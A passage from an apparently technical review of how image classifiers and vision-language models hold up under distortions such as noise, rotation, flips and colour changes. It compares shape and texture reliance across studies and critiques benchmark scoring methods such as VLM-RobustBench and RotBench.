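The size of the pieces can't explain the disagreement. Heinert and colleagues divided each image into 32 irregular cells averaging about 40 pixels wide, close to the 37 pixels in the other study. But they filled each cell with a random part of the image, so an important part such as a face could appear several times. Their cells also had no regular grid of seams. To remove texture, they repeated a smoothing process 16,384 times, spreading colours along edges but not across them. This probably removed much more texture than Burgert and colleagues' filter did.

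Whether shape or texture ranks higher therefore depends heavily on how each experiment removes them. In both studies, standard ResNets needed some evidence from small regions, whether the pattern of fur or the shape of an ear.

Heinert and colleagues also report how much accuracy each network kept under noise. The results for four of their CNNs, given as percentages, show how this relates to reliance on shape and texture.

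| Network | Accuracy without texture | Accuracy on shuffled images | Cue-conflict shape bias | Accuracy kept under noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt L | 84 | 97 | 35 | 96 |
| RegNetY | 80 | 99 | 46 | 94 |
| ResNeXt101 | 68 | 87 | 39 | 89 |
| DPN92 | 41 | 75 | 26 | 82 |

The networks that performed best on images without texture also performed best on noisy images, as the texture explanation predicts. But they also tended to do better on shuffled images, which lacked shape. Robust networks may have more evidence left when a distortion destroys some of it. Across 43 models, Heinert and colleagues found that a score based on the ability to use both shape and texture predicted robustness to corruption better than cue-conflict shape bias did, but this relation could reflect better training in general.

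Other researchers try to combine shape and texture evidence instead of favouring shape. Burgert and colleagues cite Qiu and colleagues (2024) as an example.

### Photographs, medical images and aerial views

The cues that matter also depend on the subject. Burgert and colleagues repeated their tests with ResNet-50s trained on five sets each of everyday photographs, medical images and images taken from above (remote sensing). Because the sets had different numbers of classes, they adjusted for guessing:

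adjusted accuracy = (accuracy on altered images − chance) / (accuracy on original images − chance).

A score of 1 means no loss of accuracy, and 0 means accuracy no better than guessing. With 16 equally common classes, for example, guessing is right 6.25% of the time, so a fall in accuracy from 95% to 50% gives a score of about 0.49.

| Kind of image | Cue that stood out | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
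| Everyday photographs | Local shape | Objects have characteristic parts |
| Medical images | Colour | Colour often helps with diagnosis |
| Remote sensing | Texture, and to some extent colour | Fields and housing form repeated patterns |

Removing colour substantially lowered accuracy on most of the medical image sets, but it could not affect the chest X-rays, which were already grey. Smoothing the texture did moderate harm on two sets and had little effect on the retina and skin lesion sets. The colour results are direct evidence that the mild effect of greyscale conversion on ordinary photographs doesn't carry over to every field.

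The networks for medical and aerial images started from random weights. Starting from ImageNet weights instead made the aerial networks rely more on shape and reduced the damage from removing texture or colour by up to 20%. Pretraining can therefore change which alterations harm a network, even when the final task is the same.

If noise is harmful because networks rely on texture, the aerial networks should be especially vulnerable to it. Burgert and colleagues tested neither noise nor rotation of the whole image, so their results can't confirm this.

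They also acknowledge that shape, texture and colour overlap, that no filter removes one completely while leaving the others intact, and that the filters can introduce new features. They note that the human results come from brief glimpses and a small set of categories, and so may underestimate what people can do in everyday conditions.

### Texture preference and noise

Two recent studies measured both cue preference and sensitivity to noise. *Evolution of Low-Level and Texture Human-CLIP Alignment* (Hernández-Cámara, Jaén-Lorites and colleagues, 2025) tracked a CLIP model over 65 epochs of training, measuring its preference for texture in cue-conflict images and the share of its CIFAR-100 accuracy lost to Gaussian noise. Both were highest early in training and then declined, and their correlation was 0.62.

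This fits the texture version, but it is weak evidence of a cause. Much else about the model changed over the same period, and any two quantities that decline during training will be correlated. The share of accuracy lost to noise correlated more closely (0.84) with how well the model's features matched people's ratings of image quality. Hernández-Cámara and colleagues studied only one model, so the order of events could differ in others.

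In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning*, Anilkumar Girija, Hoemann and colleagues (2026) added speckle noise to cue-conflict images. They trained a ResNet-50 on ten categories and tested it on 450 images whose shape and texture both came from those categories.

| Noise level, % | Shape answers from ResNet-50, % |
|---|---|
| 0 | 19.1 |
| 50 | 40.9 |
| 75 | 34.9 |

At the 50% level, noise more than doubled the number of shape answers, from 86 to 184. The texture version predicts this result. The noise damaged the misleading texture more than the shape, so the network could use the shape. At the 75% level, the noise had probably begun to hide the shape as well.

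In an ordinary photograph, the texture supports the right answer, so the same damage should lower accuracy. However, this is an inference from images designed to mislead, and the figures come from a single trained ResNet-50.

The paper also presents a redesigned network that gave shape answers for about 48% of the images at the highest noise level. Anilkumar Girija and colleagues attribute its advantage to a penalty on features that reveal which distortion an image contains. But the network's training images included speckle noise, and training on that kind of noise may be enough to explain the advantage.

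### Which version fits which change?

A broader version of the texture explanation best fits the evidence on noise. Standard CNNs seem to rely on local detail, which includes both repeated texture and the shape of small parts, and noise disrupts both. The stylised and edge-trained networks relied less on texture and also lost less accuracy under noise, although augmentation may explain much of their advantage.

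Local detail also helps to explain why small tilts do little harm. In a patch 37 pixels wide, a ten-degree tilt moves the middle of each edge only about three pixels relative to the centre. An ear or a wheel therefore keeps almost the same form, whereas a quarter turn leaves the ear on its side.

Local detail can't explain why left-right flips do so much less harm than up-down flips, a difference that comes from the training images.

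Reliance on shape explains the difference less well than reliance on texture. It would explain why networks tolerate mild colour changes, but so would reliance on texture, because fur in a greyscale photograph keeps its pattern of light and dark. It doesn't explain why inversion does harm unless "shape" includes which side of an outline is darker. Nor does it explain why noise does so much harm when the outlines are still easy to see.

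## Does the pattern hold in vision-language models?

A vision-language model (VLM) takes a picture and text, usually a question about the picture, and answers in text. An image encoder, typically a vision transformer, turns the picture into features, and a language model processes these features together with the question. Tests of VLMs differ from those on ImageNet because questions may be about what stands on the left or what a sign says, and a model can sometimes guess the answer without the picture.

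Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026), in *VLM-RobustBench*, applied 49 transformations to the pictures in two sets of multiple-choice questions. They used 42 of them at three strengths each and the other seven, such as flips, in a single form, for a total of 133 settings. The March 2026 version covers 11 openly available models, and its main results are averages over the nine that answered without reasoning first. The ICML 2026 version covers 15 models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. Both versions report an average loss of about 8 points for the mildest glass blur and losses of up to 34 points for the worst distortions. The figures for single transformations below come from the March version.

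The first question set, MMBench, mostly requires looking at the picture. The second, MMMU-Pro, tests expert knowledge in subjects from science to the humanities and gives ten options per question. Saxena and colleagues asked 869 questions from MMBench and 532 from MMMU-Pro, with and without the pictures. The nine models averaged 88% on MMBench with pictures and about 41% without. On MMMU-Pro they averaged 36% with pictures and 24% without.

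The difference between the two scores is the visual gain, the most that damage to the picture should normally cost. Dividing an accuracy drop by the visual gain shows how much of the picture's benefit a transformation removed:

share of gain lost = accuracy drop / (accuracy with pictures − accuracy without).

| Transformation | MMBench: drop in points | MMBench: share of gain lost, % | MMMU-Pro: drop in points | MMMU-Pro: share of gain lost, % |
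|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up-down flip | 10.3 | 22 | 4.2 | 35 |
| Inversion | 10.1 | 22 | 1.4 | 12 |
| Left-right flip | 6.9 | 15 | 3.6 | 30 |
| Histogram equalisation (spreads out the brightness levels) | 3.5 | 7 | 0.3 | 3 |
| Greyscale | 3.2 | 7 | 0.4 | 3 |
| Channel swap | 3.2 | 7 | 0.0 | 0 |
| Automatic contrast | 0.0 | 0 | −0.2 | −2 |

The colour results resemble those for ordinary classifiers. Inversion lowered scores three times as much as greyscale or a channel swap did, and solarisation at its strongest setting lowered them by about 10 points, as the edge-filter account of inversion would predict.

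The results for flips are different. A left-right flip lowers ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet by only 0.2 points, but it lowered these models' accuracy on MMBench by 6.9. An up-down flip lowers ResNet-50's accuracy by 25 points but harmed these models less, so the two flips had nearly the same effect on them.

Saxena and colleagues conclude that flips harm perception more than reasoning, because the drops were larger on MMBench. But by their own measure of visual gain, flips did more harm on MMMU-Pro, where the original pictures contributed less. The MMMU-Pro figures are less certain, though, because a drop of 3.6 points is only about 19 questions.

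### Does the correct answer survive?

Mirroring a picture doesn't change its correct ImageNet label, since a mirrored terrier is still a terrier. But it does change the answer to "Which side of the picture is the dog on?", and it makes any text harder to read. An up-down flip swaps above and below. Inverting the colours or swapping colour channels can change the answer to "What colour is the car?"

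Saxena and colleagues kept the questions and answers fixed and describe no correction for answers that change when the picture is mirrored. A model that correctly described the mirrored picture would therefore be marked wrong on a left-or-right question. The drop of 6.9 points equals about 60 of the 869 questions, so questions that depend on left and right or on reading text could explain all of it if they made up one in 14 of the total.

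MMBench contains questions of this kind. One of the five categories most affected across all transformations was "structuralized image-text understanding". The most affected was image style, where a distortion may also change the correct answer, since a solarised photograph looks less like a photograph. Researchers would need to drop the questions whose answers change, or correct those answers, to measure how much worse the models actually perform. Until then, the flip results set only an upper limit on how much mirroring impairs these models' ability to recognise what a picture shows.

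The same difficulty is more serious in tests of how objects relate to one another. In *When Relations Break*, Shin, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) rotated pictures 90 degrees clockwise and asked GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 about relations between the objects in them. They scored the responses against the answers for the upright pictures. For GPT-5.1, they also tested impulse noise at the second of five severities. The table gives accuracy drops in percentage points.

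| Question set | GPT-5.1, quarter turn | Gemini 2.5 Pro, quarter turn | Claude Sonnet 4.5, quarter turn | GPT-5.1, impulse noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reefknot, multiple choice | 5.9 | 5.2 | 6.8 | about 5.4 |
| Reefknot, yes or no | 3.6 | 3.7 | 7.1 | about 3.6 |
| R-Bench, yes or no | 1.6 | 27.0 | 7.0 | −0.2 |
| MMRel, yes or no | 31.0 | 37.6 | 33.6 | 2.5 |

The two approximate figures combine separate results for two types of question. Shin and colleagues report a 9.5-point drop under noise on R-Bench, but they seem to have subtracted from the MMRel baseline by mistake. GPT-5.1 scored 80.2% on clean R-Bench pictures and 80.4% on noisy ones.

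On Reefknot, the quarter turn and the noise lowered GPT-5.1's score by almost the same amount. On MMRel, the quarter turn lowered it 12 times as much as the noise did. A change in the correct answers could explain much of that difference, because a quarter turn puts an object that was to the left of another above or below it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 30% on the rotated MMRel pictures, well below the 50% expected from guessing. A score that low would be expected if the model often described the rotated pictures correctly but the answer key still referred to the upright ones.

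Shin and colleagues defend their scoring by pointing out that people mentally turn a picture upright before judging it. That is reasonable when the picture is obviously on its side, but the questions did not ask the models to turn it upright. In the noise part of the same paper, they left out geometric distortions because these would change the correct answers about how objects relate.

But ambiguity about the answer is only part of the explanation. Telling GPT-5.1 how far each picture was rotated hardly improved its accuracy on Reefknot, while turning the pictures back did help. A small orientation detector identified the rotation of more than 99% of the pictures, and after software corrected them, GPT-5.1 came within about half a point of its scores on upright pictures for every type of question.

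Stable accuracy can also be misleading. Shin and colleagues also tested five smaller models on R-Bench, and DeepSeek-Janus scored exactly 64.66% whether the pictures were upright or turned either way. It probably gave the same answers whatever the pictures showed.

### Are these models "spatially fragile"?

Saxena and colleagues describe current VLMs as "semantically strong but spatially fragile", but small rotations provide very little of the evidence for this. The paper doesn't report average drops for rotation, hue shifts or Gaussian noise on MMBench, but it lists the five most harmful transformations for each model at each strength. None of the three ever appears in these lists, so the drop each one causes can be no larger than the fifth-place drop. The last row gives the upper limits this implies, averaged over the nine models.

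| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 5° | 15° | 30° |
| Hue shift | 10° | 40° | 90° |
| Gaussian noise, sigma | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Largest possible average drop, points | 1.7 | 5.4 | 9.4 |

A five-degree tilt therefore lowered accuracy by less than two points, and the true drop may be much smaller. ResNet-50 loses 0.6 points at that angle and about nine at 30 degrees, so these results don't suggest that VLMs handle small rotations worse than ordinary classifiers do. On MMMU-Pro, though, rotation was among the five most harmful distortions for a few models, with drops of 1.5 to 3.4 points.

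Shot noise often lowered scores more than rotation did. On MMBench, noise at the low setting lowered the scores of at least five of the nine models more than a five-degree rotation did. At the high setting, it lowered Gemma 3's score by 12.9 points and InternVL3.5-8B's by 13.7. A 30-degree rotation lowered both models' scores by less, so the older pattern still holds for these comparisons.

The evidence for spatial fragility comes mostly from transformations other than rotation. Across the nine models and 133 settings on MMBench, accuracy fell by more than ten points in 58 cases, and the paper classes 38 of these as spatial or resampling failures. In its tables, upsampling, elastic warping, zoom blur and pixelation account for at least 37 of the 38. Rotation, shearing and changes of perspective belong to the same group but together account for at most one.

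Upsampling, which means enlarging a picture, did the most damage, with drops of 26 to 34 points at a factor of six. This is puzzling because enlargement discards nothing. Gemma 3 normally resizes every picture to the same fixed size, so enlarging one first should hardly matter, yet its accuracy fell by 32 points. The paper doesn't say whether the software cropped the enlarged picture back to its original dimensions. If it did, the models would have failed because they saw only a thirty-sixth of the scene at a factor of six.

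Elastic warping lowered the models' scores by 23 to 29 points at its strongest setting. This weakness is not specific to VLMs, since warping lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by 31 points in the older corruption benchmark.

### What the strength settings mean

Saxena and colleagues chose the strengths separately for each transformation, so the settings have no common scale, as in ImageNet-C. This weakens one of the paper's main claims, that how severe a distortion looks does not predict how much it harms a model. Glass blur at its low setting harmed models more than many other distortions did at their high settings, but that could mean that the low setting for glass blur was too strong.

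The glass blur results are also odd because the average drop for the three Qwen3-VL models shrank from 7.0 points at the low setting to 4.1 at the high one. Glass blur moves pixels short distances at random and smooths the picture, but the paper lists only the width of the smoothing for each setting. If the pixels moved equally far at every setting, the stronger smoothing may have hidden some of the scrambling.

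The Gaussian noise was also weak by the standards of earlier studies. Its highest setting, a sigma of 0.10, is near the bottom of ImageNet-C's range. At a sigma of 0.02, the models did very slightly better than on clean pictures. Good results at these settings don't show that VLMs can tolerate strong noise.

The sample size also limits the comparisons. Each MMBench question is worth 0.12 points, and the left-right flip changed about 11% of answers from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The drop measured for a single model therefore has a standard error of about 1.1 points, much larger than the 0.2-point difference between an up-down flip and inversion.

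Extra reasoning didn't make the models more robust. Averaged over all 133 settings, Qwen3-VL-8B lost about 2.5 points on MMBench when it answered directly and 3.2 when prompted to think step by step. A version trained to reason at length lost 3.0.

### The patch explanation

Saxena and colleagues suggest that the weakness comes from how vision transformers divide an image into patches. Warping and resampling change how pixels are arranged inside each patch, so the patch no longer resembles those the encoder learned from. Noise, compression and changes in brightness leave the arrangement intact, so the encoder can still extract useful features.

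DINOv2's sensitivity to quarter turns, described earlier, supports this explanation. But ResNet-50 is also vulnerable to warping, even though it has no patches. The explanation also doesn't account for the damage from inversion and solarisation, which don't move any pixels.

A direct test would be to train two VLMs in the same way, one with a patch-based encoder and one with a CNN, and compare how much accuracy each loses to warping. Another would be to scramble pixels by equal distances, either only within patches or across their boundaries. If patches are the problem, how much the patch features change should also predict which answers will go wrong. Saxena and colleagues propose the explanation as a hypothesis and did none of these tests.

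### Do VLMs really tolerate noise better?

The benchmark's favourable results on noise seem to conflict with Kim and colleagues' finding that CLIP-based encoders are more sensitive to noise than supervised vision transformers. Much of the conflict disappears when the tests are made comparable.

Kim and colleagues used Gaussian noise with a sigma of 0.2 to 0.44, at least twice as strong as the strongest Gaussian noise in VLM-RobustBench. The shot noise is a closer match. In the usual formula, a pixel of brightness x on a scale from 0 to 1 receives noise with a standard deviation of √(x/c), where a smaller c means more noise. Saxena and colleagues set c to 5 at the high setting, so for a mid-grey pixel

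√(0.5/5) ≈ 0.32.

This noise lowered the nine models' accuracy on MMBench by about 8.5 points on average, or 18% of the visual gain. In Kim and colleagues' tests, a supervised ViT-Base with 16-pixel patches lost 13.3 of its 84.5 points, or 16%. By this rough comparison, VLMs handle noise no better than an ordinary vision transformer. They lose fewer points partly because they can answer many questions without seeing the picture.

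The task matters too, since a short list of options is easier to choose from than ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Resolution could help or hurt. Shrinking a noisy picture reduces the noise, but models with a higher input resolution lost more accuracy in Kim and colleagues' tests. The encoders also differ. Gemma 3, for instance, uses SigLIP rather than CLIP.

Noise tolerance varied widely between model families. Under the strongest shot noise, the Qwen3-VL models lost 5.1 points on average and the Molmo2 models 5.6, while the InternVL3.5 models lost 12.4 and Gemma 3 12.9.

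### Pictures that contain text

In a pilot study, *How Robust is OCR-Reasoning?* (Cheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) compared 18 distortions on six VLMs, including GPT-5.2, using 100 questions that require a model to read text in a picture and reason about it. Reading text depends on fine detail, but a slight tilt doesn't change what the text says, so the original answers remain correct.

They also tried to make the distortions comparable in strength by adjusting each one until the altered picture was a set distance from the original on LPIPS. This measure compares the features a trained network extracts from two pictures, and its developers tuned it to match human judgements of similarity. The table shows the average share of accuracy lost across four such distances.

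| Distortion | Share of accuracy lost, % |
|---|---|
| Pixelation | 46 |
| Elastic warping | 31 |
| "Color shift" | 23 |
| Slight rotation | 14 |
| Impulse noise | 14 |
| Gaussian noise | 12 |
| Shot noise | 9 |
| Brightness | 6 |
| Contrast | 4 |

Slight rotation did about as much harm as noise. With only 100 questions, the small differences between them mean little, but the results don't show the wide gap found in ordinary classifiers. In the main benchmark, "color shift" means moving the colour channels a few pixels out of line with one another, which blurs the edges of letters. The large harm it did therefore doesn't contradict the finding that mild colour changes are harmless.

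LPIPS is also a biased measure because it compares features position by position, so even a tiny tilt can count as a large change. The matching may therefore have paired very small tilts with clearly visible noise. If so, these models are more sensitive to rotation than they appear in the table.

Cheng and colleagues chose five of the distortions for their main benchmark of 812 questions, but neither rotation nor noise was among them. Under the worst distortion, models kept an average of 68% of their accuracy on charts, tables and geometry diagrams, compared with 83% on documents and photographed text.

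### Recognising a rotation is not tolerating it

A model can tolerate a rotation without being able to detect it. If its features are perfectly invariant to rotation, they contain no information about the angle. A model's failure to identify the angle is therefore not evidence that rotation harms its other answers.

*RotBench* (Niu, Cho and colleagues, 2025) tests whether VLMs can identify if a picture has been rotated by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees anticlockwise. The table gives accuracy in per cent on the smaller of its two image sets, which has 50 pictures.

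| Viewer | 0° | 90° | 180° | 270° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 99 | 99 | 99 | 97 |
| GPT-5 | 100 | 41 | 81 | 59 |
| o3 | 100 | 45 | 70 | 48 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 | 50 | 72 | 40 |
| GPT-4o | 87 | 65 | 85 | 21 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 95 | 57 | 3 | 15 |

The human scores are high partly because Niu and colleagues discarded any picture that at least two of their three evaluators got wrong. The models still did badly. GPT-5's scores at 90 and 270 degrees average 50%, which is what it would get by always detecting that a picture was on its side and guessing the direction at random.

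Niu and colleagues fine-tuned the Qwen model on 1,000 other photographs, but this didn't fix the problem. Its accuracy on upside-down pictures rose to about 80%, while on sideways pictures, whenever accuracy rose at 90 degrees it fell at 270, and vice versa. A voting method with GPT-4o worked better. They gave the model four copies of each picture, each rotated further, then subtracted the extra rotation from each answer and took the most common result. This was right for 80% to 88% of pictures at every angle. The method requires four answers per picture and a known set of possible angles.

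Naming distortions in general is also hard for people. In *DistortBench*, Goyal asked 18 VLMs to identify the type and strength of 27 distortions, including two kinds of rotation. The best model was right 61.9% of the time, compared with 60.2% for the average person and 65.7% for a majority vote of people.

Niu and colleagues suggest that the image encoder may not pass on enough information about direction, or that the language model may not use it. The information is certainly in the pixels, given how well the small detector did in Shin and colleagues' tests. Tolerance of mirroring offers another possible reason. Let H be a left-right flip and R₉₀ and R₂₇₀ the two sideways rotations. Mirroring a picture that lies on one side gives a mirrored picture lying on the other:

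H R₉₀ x = R₂₇₀ H x.

If an encoder's features f are the same for a picture and its mirror image, then

f(R₉₀ x) = f(R₂₇₀ H x).

An encoder fully invariant to mirroring could not tell the two directions of rotation apart, because a mirrored photograph usually looks as ordinary as the original. Real encoders are not fully invariant, but encoding left and right only weakly could still cause this confusion. Mirroring an upside-down picture leaves it upside down, which fits the much better scores of most of the models at 180 degrees.
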